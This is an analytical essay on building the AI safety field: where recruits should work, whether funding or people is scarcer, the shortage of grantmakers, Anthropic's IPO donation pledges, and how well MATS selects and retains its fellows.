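Relocation is the most expensive choice, but it gives a recruit the best supervision. It often makes sense for a researcher whose work would be the same anywhere, but much less for an advocate, who would leave behind the officials they were meant to influence.

The home country also loses someone who might have taught students or advised ministers. Sumaya Nur Adan, another author of the paper on "bystander" countries, became a senior adviser on AI risk in the British government's technology department, according to IAPS. Britain gained expertise that an African government could have used. But her projects have involved the African Commission, and a reader of the Nigerian organiser's post recommends the work of her new research centre. So people who leave can still help their home region, although nobody seems to have measured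 how often they do.

Remote hiring avoids the visa fee and lets the recruit keep their local contacts. It suits an experienced researcher or programmer who needs to talk to a supervisor only once or twice a week. A junior recruit who gets stuck in the morning may have to wait until evening for help. The recruit also works on the employer's priorities, so the home country gains a salary and some expertise but not necessarily an organisation of its own.

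Funding a local organisation can be remarkably cheap. Coefficient Giving gave Cecil Abungu $294,000 to organise a research fellowship for students and recent graduates in English-speaking Africa, less than Anthropic's advertised salary for one alignment researcher. The Cape Town fellowship cost about $20,500 per fellow, including housing, travel and a share of the research managers' pay. The proposed visa fee of $103,265 would have paid for the five places that stayed empty. (A visa lets someone work for years, of course, while a fellowship lasts three months.)

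Part of the saving comes from paying people less. ILINA's $5,000 is about half what its fellows would earn for four months of half-time work at MATS's rate, and ILINA has sought money to pay $12,000. A graduate with a family to support may turn down $5,000 even if living costs are much lower in Nairobi than in Berkeley.

The main objection to small local groups is that they may have nobody senior enough to judge the research. In Cape Town, mentors at places such as MIT and Google DeepMind filled that role, while research managers on site gave day-to-day help. Another proposal, *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, would send an experienced person to a new city for three to six months to help start a hub and then mentor it remotely. That seems a good way to start an organisation, but someone good at founding hubs may not be able to supervise experiments. A hub that also houses remote employees of foreign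 organisations would give local juniors experienced people to learn from.

The other objection is that people need to be close to the labs and governments that make the important decisions. Researchers have a strong reason to be near a lab if their work depends on its unpublished results or conversations with its staff. For policy work, the best location depends on which government one wants to influence. MATS regards daily contact with other fellows and researchers as a core part of its programme. But about three-quarters of fellows go on to an extension of 6 to 12 months, during which they can work remotely. A fellow from India could spend ten weeks making contacts in Berkeley and then work from home with an experienced mentor. For many junior researchers, this is probably better than moving for good or never meeting their colleagues.

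PIBBSS could soon provide some direct evidence on how much location matters. It held its summer 2026 fellowship in London, and its winter fellowship brings about 20 researchers to Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. If it publishes what both groups are doing two years later, along with their earlier experience, funders can see whether the researchers in Cape Town did worse because they were so far from the labs.

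## Whether money or people is the tighter limit

The Cape Town fellowship could have filled its five empty places with about $100,000 more. In the same year, Coefficient Giving was on course to commit over $1 billion, and its staff complained that there were too few of them to give money away faster. People in AI safety have argued for more than a decade about whether a shortage of money or of people is more typical, and the popular answer has changed several times.

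### How the answer changed

The argument began in effective altruism, where many people planned to "earn to give" by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), Benjamin Todd argued that too many people were doing this. He described a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding one paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than donating the equivalent of their salary.

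AI safety was one of Todd's examples of a shortage of people. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy added only $1 million because it judged this enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd thought higher salaries wouldn't help much, since the skills took years to learn and few people were interested. He expected the shortage to get worse within two to five years as donors grew richer.

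80,000 Hours also surveyed effective altruist organisations on how much money they would give up to keep a recent hire, and many named very large sums. In a 2019 survey, the organisations rated their talent shortage 3 out of 5 and their funding shortage 1 out of 5, according to agent18 in *Is EA bottlenecked*.

Several people objected. *EA doesn't have a talent gap* argued that the answer differs by cause, and that someone who cares most about global poverty can do a lot of good by earning to give. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*, Vipul Naik suggested that employers who complained of a talent shortage might simply be paying too little. By about 2019 others thought there was enough money and enough willing people, but too few people with the experience to judge which people and projects to back.

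By 2018, 80,000 Hours had narrowed its own claim. Its article *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* says that fields lack specific skills and rarely lack "talent" in general. For AI, it lists machine learning researchers who could do field-defining work, people who could run small non-profits, strategy researchers, and policy experts who could get influential government jobs. Employers would give much the same list today.

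By 2021 AI safety was much shorter of people than of money, mainly because of the fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund may have roughly doubled the money available for AI safety, and some people quit their jobs to start safety organisations. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, some charities lost grants they had been counting on, and others had to return money they had already received. The people who had moved into AI safety were now competing for about as much money as before the boom, so funders could be much choosier.

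Then Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, stopped funding some areas in 2024. Good Ventures said these areas made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. The groups affected included some right-of-centre think tanks, organisations in the rationalist community and researchers studying whether AI systems could be sentient. Good Ventures later became willing to consider some of this work again, and the forum version of *An update from Good Ventures* now has a note pointing to an October 2025 update.

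That same month, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) called efforts to reduce AI risks "profoundly underfunded". Seven months later, Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser wrote that the field was extremely short of grantmakers. Both statements can be true, since Coefficient Giving wanted other donors to fund what Good Ventures wouldn't and also wanted more staff. But each time, it stressed the shortage it was trying to fill.

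### What surveys of employers can show

An employer may put a very high value on its existing staff and still be right not to hire. Suppose an organisation pays someone $100,000 a year for work it values at $500,000. It should be willing to give up $400,000 in donations to avoid losing that person for a year. Now suppose it considers hiring a second person for similar work. The search takes up staff time worth *C*, and there is a probability *p* that the new person is equally good. If a bad hire produces nothing, the expected gain in the first year, in dollars, is

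500,000*p* − 100,000 − *C*

With *p* = ½ and *C* = $150,000, the gain is zero. 80,000 Hours made the same point about its own surveys in 2018, noting that a hiring round brings costs, delays and risks that keeping a current employee does not.

The answers also depend on how much money the employer already has. An organisation with three years' spending in the bank can easily give up a donation that one about to miss its payroll would need. And surveys miss groups that never started because nobody would fund them.

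Another problem is that employers describe their needs for the next year or so, while someone choosing a career needs to know what employers will want over a much longer period. 80,000 Hours found that some jobs that had been hard to fill attracted many good applicants only a couple of years later.

Surveys can still show which kinds of people employers struggle to find at the salaries they offer, but not whether higher salaries would solve the problem, as Naik suspected. 80,000 Hours gave one reason why higher salaries may not. If an organisation with ten equally paid employees has to offer 10% more to attract an eleventh, it may have to give everyone else the same raise. It then spends 1.1 of the old salaries on the new hire and another 1.0 on the raises, so one extra person costs more than two did before.

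### Grantmakers as a talent pool

Grantmaking is one of the generalist jobs that employers find hard to fill. Grantmakers judge applications, search for founders, and press applicants to be more ambitious. For example, the researcher Jason Gross once asked for $10,000 to pay for computing. After several conversations with a grantmaker, he and a colleague received $1 million and then founded Theorem, a company that checks whether AI-written code is correct. Coefficient Giving now lists Theorem among its successes.

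Hazell's estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers was a 20-minute, low-confidence guess that counted only people who investigate and recommend grants. Including programme leaders and advisers raised the estimate to 70 to 90. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, gives staff numbers for 11 funders that total 109, including 70 at Coefficient Giving. Some of the 109 presumably do work other than grantmaking, so the two counts are compatible.

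The amounts these people handle are growing fast. The bulletin's figures add up to about $550 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, although some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The 2026 total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. Divided among the 109 people, that total would still average about $16 million each. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser told applicants that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year.

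It is less clear who can do this job. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says there is no well-developed route into it, and that applicants without both knowledge of AI safety and professional experience find it hard to get hired. Muehlhauser said many of the jobs suit people straight out of university. He named four people his team had hired at about that stage, all of whom had directed a lot of money within 18 months. A reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser also said, however, that Coefficient Giving can take on only so many juniors before it needs more experienced managers, a problem research organisations share.

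In May 2026 Coefficient Giving extended a deadline because too few people had applied. More than 1,500 people eventually applied, according to a rejection email that one of them posted in the comments. Several readers concluded that there was no real shortage. The email said that the candidates who stood out had meaningful earlier contact with the field, proposed good projects and did well on a short assignment. So Coefficient Giving probably was short of people with the knowledge it wanted, as other employers of generalists are, but with so many applicants, it is hard to believe that nobody else could have learned the job.

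Readers suggested ways to train more grantmakers. Peter Slattery proposed letting many people start by making very small grants or working part-time, then giving larger budgets to those who choose well. Another reader noted that funders in other fields pay part-time outside reviewers so they can handle more applications. Experienced grantmakers from other fields could also handle at least routine renewals while they learn enough about AI safety to judge new projects.

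Marcus Abramovitch doubted that the field needs many more grantmakers. He divided an estimated 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, or about three organisations of ten people each. Many of those people work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the important number is how many people could work on AI safety if funded, and that creating new organisations takes far more time than renewing a grant. Abramovitch wasn't persuaded, and argued that if there is plenty of money and little to spend it on, some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

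### Whether the shortage goes beyond grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's spending is the best evidence on whether money or people is the tighter limit. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, but when it announced its plans to expand, it said staff time was the main thing holding it back.

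The record of its technical safety team is more revealing. That team made about $40 million in grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, while its staff tripled. One of its grantmakers judged that the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. A simple model helps to interpret this. Suppose donors make *M* dollars available in a year, *g* grantmakers can each assess *k* dollars' worth of grants, and good projects could use *P* dollars. Then

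spending = min(*M*, *gk*, *P*)

When the staff tripled, spending rose 3.5-fold with no reported loss of quality. If a shortage of good projects had held spending down in 2024, the grants would have got worse, so *gk* was probably the smallest of the three. This is good evidence of a shortage of grantmakers, and some evidence against a general shortage of people at that time, since the grantmakers evidently found capable researchers to fund. A researcher who could have used some of that money in 2024 would have said that the field was short of funding.

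The evidence has weaknesses. The team was judging its own recent grants in a post meant to attract applicants. Coefficient Giving also had reasons to spend more in 2025 regardless of its staffing, and it said AI progress had brought many more qualified researchers into the field, so *P* may have grown along with *g*.

By 2026 good projects were probably harder to find than money, at least in some areas. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, had already complained of too few promising applications. Chen writes in *Sixteen schemes for AI safety* that hiring good people is already the top problem for most AI safety organisations. Chen was recruiting for his own incubator, but employers told MATS and Kairos much the same thing.

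Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, set out what grantmakers might do in four situations.

| | Little money | Plenty of money |
|---|---|---|
| Many strong applicants | Choose carefully, perhaps with few staff | Accept most strong applicants, and check for harmful projects |
| Few strong applicants | Do other work, or raise money | Either do other work or search for founders |

Scher thought the field was closest to having plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, the value of another grantmaker depends on whether grantmakers can create good organisations by searching for founders. Scher doubted they could, because field-building is usually hard, and wanted much more evidence. Muehlhauser reported strong success so far, and Coefficient Giving's large grants to new organisations provide some early evidence, but most of those organisations are too young to judge.

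Scott Alexander, a writer who sometimes recommends grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), made a different objection. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He asked why Coefficient Giving can't do the same, if this works.

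Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, have received a grant recently, or be waiting for someone to review it. Or it might do some good with the money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Waiting for a review is clearly a result of having too few grantmakers. But an organisation that wants other donors is short of those donors' money, and a funder that turns down a useful project to save money for a better one is treating money as scarce.

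A funder can also raise *k* by spending less time on each grant. Coefficient Giving now requires active approval from only one person besides the investigator for a typical grant. Hazell, who has since left for another funder, thought AI safety grantmakers in general had begun to investigate grants less thoroughly. Faster investigations let funders spend more without hiring, but they don't help if there is nobody good to fund.

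### Anthropic's shares

The balance may shift again because Anthropic is now a public company. On 18 November 2026 it priced its shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains how some of this wealth could reach charities.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. It can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50%, which would next happen at about $124.50 a share. About half the staff have joined a donation programme in which the company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. The seven founders have separately said they will give away 80% of their shares.

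| Source | Value at $87.64 a share (23 November) | When it could start to move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Staff pledges and company match | About $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | About $118 billion | Partly from about May 2027, fully by November 2027 |

Almost none of this money is available now. Lockup agreements stop insiders from selling straight after a listing, so most shareholders must wait up to 180 days and the founders up to 365. Either period could end a little sooner after certain financial results. Some of the staff's shares will go into donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor claim a tax deduction now and choose charities later. These accounts don't have to pay out in any given year.

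The founders' pledges are the least certain. Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. All the values also depend on the share price. The fund, the staff's pledges and the match together lost about $12 billion in value between 19 and 23 November.

Nobody has decided how much will go to AI safety. If donors spend the $144 billion from the fund and the staff programme evenly over ten years, giving 1% to AI safety would add $144 million a year, far less than Coefficient Giving currently spends. Giving 10% would add $1.4 billion a year, more than doubling that spending. Bradley Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that Anthropic will keep much of its safety research inside the company and has named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the fund. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*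 (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne, describes global health and animal welfare charities that hope for a share. Global health researchers have also made bids, and the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* includes a post arguing that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively.

### Ransohoff's estimate and the replies

Much of the excitement began before the listing. In a May 2026 essay, *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, predicted that hundreds of billions of dollars in charitable capital would soon become available. She estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to charitable spending, and argued that too few people and organisations were ready to use the money.

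Some people doubt that the money will arrive so quickly. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one contributor objects that in earlier waves of wealth the rich gave away only about 1% to 1.5% of their assets a year, while Ransohoff assumed about 10%. At the historical rate, with everything else unchanged, Ransohoff's estimate would fall to about $4 billion to $15 billion a year. The same contributor says the estimate could also be far too low. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) describes similar excitement in the past over the Giving Pledge and donor-advised funds, and predicts less change than Ransohoff does.

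The OpenAI Foundation shows how large the gap between wealth and spending can be. Ransohoff valued its stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. The funder bulletin put its expected 2026 spending on AI resilience at $250 million, about 0.1% of that. The foundation also funds other causes, and it had only two staff members working on AI resilience.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that charities have the talent to use AI wealth. The United States already has 1.8 million non-profits, which use roughly $600 billion in donations a year. The extra money Ransohoff estimates would increase that by 6% to 17%, which an established sector could probably manage. But this doesn't help AI safety much. McAleese found only 115 organisations in the whole field in 2025, and the bulletin's figures imply that their funding could more than triple in a year. To use more money, an alignment group has to find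 someone who knows which experiments are worth running, which is harder than buying more food or hiring more drivers for a food bank.

### Where money is still short

Political work is the clearest case. An American private foundation can't pay for election campaigns and faces tight limits on supporting lobbying, so Good Ventures can do little here despite its wealth. Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Individuals and companies can still give their own money. Anthropic donated $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards. That is more than most funders in the bulletin expected to give to all their grantees that year, but it doesn't help advocacy groups that Anthropic would rather not support.

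Some groups need money from a particular kind of donor. A conservative think tank gains more credibility from conservative donors, and a European group may not want to look like an American project. Coefficient Giving therefore argues that money from different donors is less interchangeable in policy work than in, say, delivering medicines.

Many organisations also limit the share of their budget that they take from one source. If an organisation accepts at most a share *c* from its main funder, each dollar from someone else allows it to take up to

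*c* / (1 − *c*)

dollars more from the main funder. With a limit of one-half, another donor's dollar brings in one more dollar. With a limit of 80%, it could bring in four. This helps explain why Coefficient Giving thinks it can usually find outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It made that estimate itself while offering to advise such donors, but the reasoning is sound where the main funder really does have more money waiting.

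Concentration matters for the same reason. Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the 2025 money in the bulletin, and would provide about 56% in 2026 if the forecasts are right. A project that doesn't fit the priorities of such a large funder may have nowhere else to go. In early 2025, one SFF recommender guessed that groups in the areas Good Ventures had left could reach only about a quarter of the available money, and that they faced a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as other groups did. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* says Good Ventures was approaching the spending level its founders had planned, which was another reason to seek other donors.

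New groups also struggle to get funding, even though Coefficient Giving has money it has not yet spent. A grantmaker with $30 million to direct can't spend weeks on a request for $50,000. Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals so that staff could search for founders. That may have been a good use of their time, but people with small projects and no contacts lost a place to apply. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gives small grants to individuals and new projects, was in transition in 2026 and warned of possible delays.

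Employers looking for experienced researchers or programme managers are mostly short of people, while some advocates, small projects and fellowships abroad are short of money. Giving both groups the same kind of help would therefore waste much of it.

### Prizes, small grants and other ways to spend

If grantmakers are scarce, donors could fund work in ways that need fewer of them. An entry in a 2026 essay competition proposed offering prizes for specific results, alongside ordinary grants. Donors might offer $100 million or more for solving a hard safety problem, and $50,000 to $500,000 for smaller results such as reproducing a paper's main claim. They could also promise to subsidise the first purchases of any tool that met a published standard. Governments and the Gates Foundation made a similar $1.5 billion promise to makers of pneumococcal vaccines in 2007.

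The best-known success is the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft. Twenty-six teams spent more than $100 million trying to win it, which supporters point out is ten times the prize's value. Even sharing the prize would not have covered the teams' costs, so their backers must have wanted something else, such as fame or a future business. Few safety researchers have backers like that. A prize pays only the winner, and only at the end, so it suits companies and rich enthusiasts better than a new graduate who needs a salary.

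Prize rules are also hard to write. A prize could work for security software, which experts can test by attacking it. Nobody has an equally good test of whether a system more capable than people is safe. A prize with a poor test would reward people for passing it, even if their systems were unsafe, and writing a better test takes the same expert judgement as grantmaking. Prizes would therefore help most with narrow technical problems and very little with advocacy or training.

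Spreading decisions among more people may be easier. Manifund lets selected people, called regrantors, make grants independently, often within days. In 2025 it made 234 grants, averaging about $26,000 and totaling about $6 million, with roughly one full-time employee. Coefficient Giving's 226 public grants averaged about $1.8 million. The comparison overstates Manifund's efficiency because its regrantors are mostly not on its payroll, but it shows that a small staff can handle many small grants if it lets others decide. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, plans to run four rounds a year using SFF's method, in which several recommenders judge the same applications.

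### Donors with a stake in a lab

Money from Anthropic's staff could make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, provided that they don't all ask Coefficient Giving where to send it. But it could also give people with shares in one AI company a great deal of influence over the organisations that are supposed to check on AI companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* examined this risk before the listing. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.)

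The concern doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Someone who works at Anthropic probably believes that a careful company can develop very powerful AI safely, and so will see more value in alignment research and testing than in a campaign to stop the company. Transformer wrote that PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were unlikely to receive much of the money. If the donors are wrong about the best strategy, their money could lead more of the field to pursue the wrong one.

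Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised effective altruism, would still welcome donations from Anthropic's staff that improve their own industry, because they understand it so well. He also thinks that paying people to hold you accountable always carries some risk.

Organisations handle that risk differently. METR, which tests AI models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from the large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on donations from lab employees when Transformer checked. A strict rule like METR's seems right for an evaluator whose findings could delay a product, but it means METR needs donors without ties to the labs even in a year when Anthropic's employees have billions to give.

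## Whether fast growth lowers quality, and where recruits end up

Donations as large as Anthropic's staff have promised would let AI safety organisations train and hire far more people. The money would also attract applicants who mainly want a good salary or a prestigious job. Some people in the field worry that this kind of growth makes good recruits harder to spot and leaves too few people who understand why the work matters.

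Kidd has written that he doesn't really understand the worry that fast growth lowers quality. In *AI safety undervalues founders* he argued that the field can welcome many newcomers and still set high standards for grants and selective programmes. Forums can make weak posts less visible, and as a last resort funders can slow growth by giving less. Most clever people don't work on AI safety, so newcomers might raise the average quality. Even if they lowered it, he expected the field to achieve more in total.

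### How more applicants can make selection worse

For example, a hypothetical programme has a test that 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones pass. At first 1,000 people apply, of whom 5% are suitable. Then the field becomes fashionable and 3,000 people apply, of whom only 2% are suitable.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 60 |
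| Suitable applicants who pass | 40 | 48 |
| Others who pass | 95 | 294 |
| Suitable share of those who pass | 30% | 14% |

The larger intake still includes eight more suitable people. But if the programme has only 40 places and fills them at random from those who pass, it gets about 12 suitable people before the boom and fewer than 6 after it.

Kidd's remedy amounts to adding a second test. If that test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, 38 suitable people and 29 others pass both, so 57% of those left are suitable. But someone has to assess 342 people closely instead of 135, and the people who can judge them well are already busy.

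The example so far assumes that the test stays equally accurate. Kidd's most persistent critic thinks its accuracy also falls, because people who want a post learn what selectors reward and imitate it. If 20% of unsuitable applicants learn to pass the first test, 636 people pass, and the 48 suitable ones make up less than 8% of them.

The critic compared this to a used-car market in which buyers can't recognise the bad cars, so they offer less for every car and owners of good cars stop selling. A grantmaker who can't tell strong applicants from weak ones will likewise trust all of them less, and able people with other options may not bother to apply.

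Rejected applicants can also press for lower standards, especially if they already consider themselves part of the field. The critic pointed to elite universities, which face pressure to relax admissions and inflate grades. Kidd had felt little such pressure at MATS but wondered whether it would come with time, and he added that universities have survived it.

Growth also leaves fewer experienced people to teach each newcomer. If a field grows by a fraction *g* in a year and nobody leaves, the share of people with less than a year's experience is

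*g* / (1 + *g*)

Kidd estimated that the number of working researchers grows 25% a year, which means a fifth of the field is new. If the field doubles in a year, half of it is new, and if it triples, there are two newcomers for every existing member. Kidd noted that frontier AI companies had grown two- to threefold a year without seeming to worry about diluting quality. But those companies can tell from their sales figures when their work gets worse.

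### The argument over MATS's fellows

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. It accepted every would-be mentor in 2022 and 27% for its winter 2026 programme. Kidd said MATS had raised its standard with every programme for four years. As evidence, he cited rising mentor ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a timed coding test.

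The critic thought it obvious that the typical fellow had become worse, and said that half the fellows could not really explain at the end of the programme why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd thought this was wrong. But he agreed that fellows were probably spending more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than they had three years earlier, and he considered that a good thing.

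The acceptance rate can't show whether fast growth lowers quality, as Kidd acknowledged. The hypothetical programme with 40 places accepts 4% of applicants before the boom and 1.3% after it, but its share of suitable fellows halves.

Mentor ratings are more useful, but they show neither the steady rise that Kidd described nor a decline. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026) gives average ratings of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of ten for four successive cohorts. The analysis is unsigned, and an AI seems to have written much of it. The winter 2026 cohort had the highest average, but it had not begun when Kidd made his claim, although he may have been comparing recent fellows with those of 2022. Different mentors rated different cohorts, and MATS doesn't seem to have published the ratings that individual mentors gave over time, which the critic most wanted to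 see.

The ratings are also weak evidence of whether fellows understand AI risk. Mentors score each fellow on technical skill, research, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. According to a summary of the same analysis, MATS (2026), fellows who score well on one usually score well on all. A mentor who likes a fellow's experiments may give a high mark for AI safety knowledge without discussing the subject.

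Coding scores are even less informative. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a better CodeSignal score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time, but the scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of fellows. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) finds that better coders tended to get lower ratings for AI safety knowledge in two cohorts, while a third showed almost no relation. A programme that favours good coders could therefore improve on Kidd's technical measures while its fellows understand less about AI risk.

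Kidd attributed the change the critic had noticed to a shift from theoretical to experimental mentors. He thought strong connectors had become a smaller share of fellows, but that their number had generally risen as MATS grew. Another commenter was harsher and accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems, though the accusation turned out to be about two mentors.

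The typical fellow may not matter much anyway. In a discussion of the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, someone involved in the review thought it plausible that the best one to five fellows produce most of the programme's impact. MATS can't easily identify those people in advance, because application data explained only 8–34% of the variation in fellows' later ratings. That is a good argument for a larger intake, provided mentors still have enough time for the best fellows. It will matter more now that MATS is moving to three fellowships a year, a change described in the *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announcement.

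### How many fellows stay in AI safety

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. It does not seem to have published how it checked these figures or which jobs it counted.

An earlier figure of 78%, from the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, is easier to examine. For that analysis, 72 alumni, 46% of those asked, answered a survey in 2024. The 78% combines the 49% who had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control with the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Independent research can mean a well-funded project or a few months of unpaid work between job applications.

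MATS must have surveyed about 157 people, and roughly 56 of those who replied were working on alignment. The true share could have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 who didn't reply were working on it, to 90%, if all of them were. People who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, so the true share was probably below the 78% among those who replied.

Other programmes may keep fewer people in the field than MATS, which Zurek notes is unusually prestigious in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. She expects fewer people to stay after short or remote fellowships. In the dataset of more than 600 fellowship alumni, around 80% also seemed to be working in AI safety, but its compiler had classified them quickly and by eye.

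Even if the 80% figure were reliable, it would not show how many people entered AI safety because of a programme. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have entered the field without the programme.

In a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, cited by 80,000 Hours, more than 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their path. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, uses such surveys to argue that many people now joining research and policy organisations would do more good by training and recruiting others. But the survey left out people who took part in these projects and went into other work. Coefficient Giving also funds many of the projects, so it has an interest in finding that they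 work.

A better method would be to follow people a programme almost accepted, as the People Lab did with finalists for public service fellowships. For summer 2026, MATS received about 2,200 applications, made about 120 offers and put about 63 others on a waiting list. Since applications predict performance so poorly, the people on the waiting list are probably much like the weaker half of those who got in.

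Suppose that in two years 80% of the fellows and 50% of the people on the waiting list work in AI safety. MATS could claim credit for about 30 percentage points, or 36 careers out of 120. Groups of this size are large enough for such a gap to be detectable, but chance alone would produce a 10-point gap about one time in seven. Some people on the waiting list will also join other fellowships, which would make MATS look less useful than it is. No AI safety programme seems to have published a comparison like this, although they already have the necessary names and scores.

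### The cost of one career change

According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, the stipend and computing budget for that programme came to $27,000 per fellow, not counting housing, travel or staff. The cost of one career change is the cost per fellow divided by the share of fellows who enter AI safety because of the programme.

| Share who enter because of the programme | Minimum cost per career change |
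|---|---|
| 80% | About $34,000 |
| 30% | $90,000 |
| 10% | $270,000 |

The first row credits MATS with every alumnus who works in the field, which is certainly too generous. Even $270,000 could be good value for someone who does useful work for ten years, but it is poor value if an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken the same job. The table also leaves out the mentors' time.

A programme can also help people enter the field sooner. If MATS's only effect were to bring every fellow into AI safety six months earlier, it would pay at least $54,000 for each extra year of work, which would be cheap for a capable researcher.

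### Safety jobs at frontier labs

MATS's 80% presumably includes people on the safety teams of frontier labs, and people in AI safety disagree about whether those jobs reduce risk.

Staff at a lab can study its most advanced models before release and change how the company trains them. Kidd wants more people at Anthropic to prepare for the safety levels that its policy reserves for more dangerous future models. He also hopes to reduce the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI system safe, so that companies are more willing to accept it.

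Kidd said in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that most of the field's money and people support a plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. The plan works only if AI speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up the development of more powerful AI. Labs have the best models for this research, so the plan is a strong reason to work there. Opponents expect that any AI capable enough to help would already be dangerous.

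Kidd's critic thought the world would be in much the same position if nobody had done the labs' applied safety work. The critic cited Kimi K2, a Chinese model that seemed about as well aligned as Anthropic's. That is weak evidence, because Kimi's developers could have used methods that Western safety researchers had published.

The critic's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that safety researchers can help by showing how difficult alignment is, but those at labs are under pressure to understate the difficulty and the danger. Employees who own shares in their lab also lose money if the public or the government turns against it.

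Some jobs are hard to classify as either safety work or work that makes AI more capable. MATS listed one alumnus in the second group, but the alumnus described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". (Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text.) Making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer, but also makes it easier to sell.

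Kidd's 2023 reply to worries about growth, *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, argues that an extra researcher matters more in safety because so few people work on it. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 people making AI more capable, and a programme sends 80 people to the first group and 10 to the second. Safety research then grows by 8% and capabilities work by 0.05%. MATS's own career data suggest this eight-to-one ratio.

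But the calculation depends on who belongs in which group. If half of the 80 have safety jobs that mostly help a lab sell its models, the programme has sent 40 people to safety and 50 to the other group. A rough count of about 650 alumni of nine fellowships found about 30 at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The count doesn't measure how many of those on the safety teams do work that the critic would consider useful.

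Programmes also influence which jobs their fellows want. A reader of the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* suggested that MATS had been slow to follow the field's growing interest in policy, and that its choice of mentors and fellows might produce a disproportionate number of people who wanted to join labs. MATS has since added tracks in policy and technical governance.

A lab job is easiest to defend when it involves securing model weights, or testing for dangerous abilities with enough authority to delay a release, and hardest when the company would need the same work done to sell its product. Programmes that count alumni at labs as successes should therefore publish what those people do there.

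### Selecting for commitment

A fellowship can't control what people do after they leave. One of the few ways it can influence their choices is to admit people who already care about AI risk. But these people may still join AI companies. Jacob Tsimerman, for example, joined OpenAI because he was worried about AI.

Selectors can ask applicants how their work would reduce the risk from AI. MATS scores the answers, and the analysis of its admissions recommends that it keep doing so but not trust the scores blindly. The analysis found a checklist of past AI safety activities less useful. Applicants can rehearse an answer or have an AI write one, so some people prefer evidence of sacrifice, such as accepting low pay, working unpaid or applying repeatedly.

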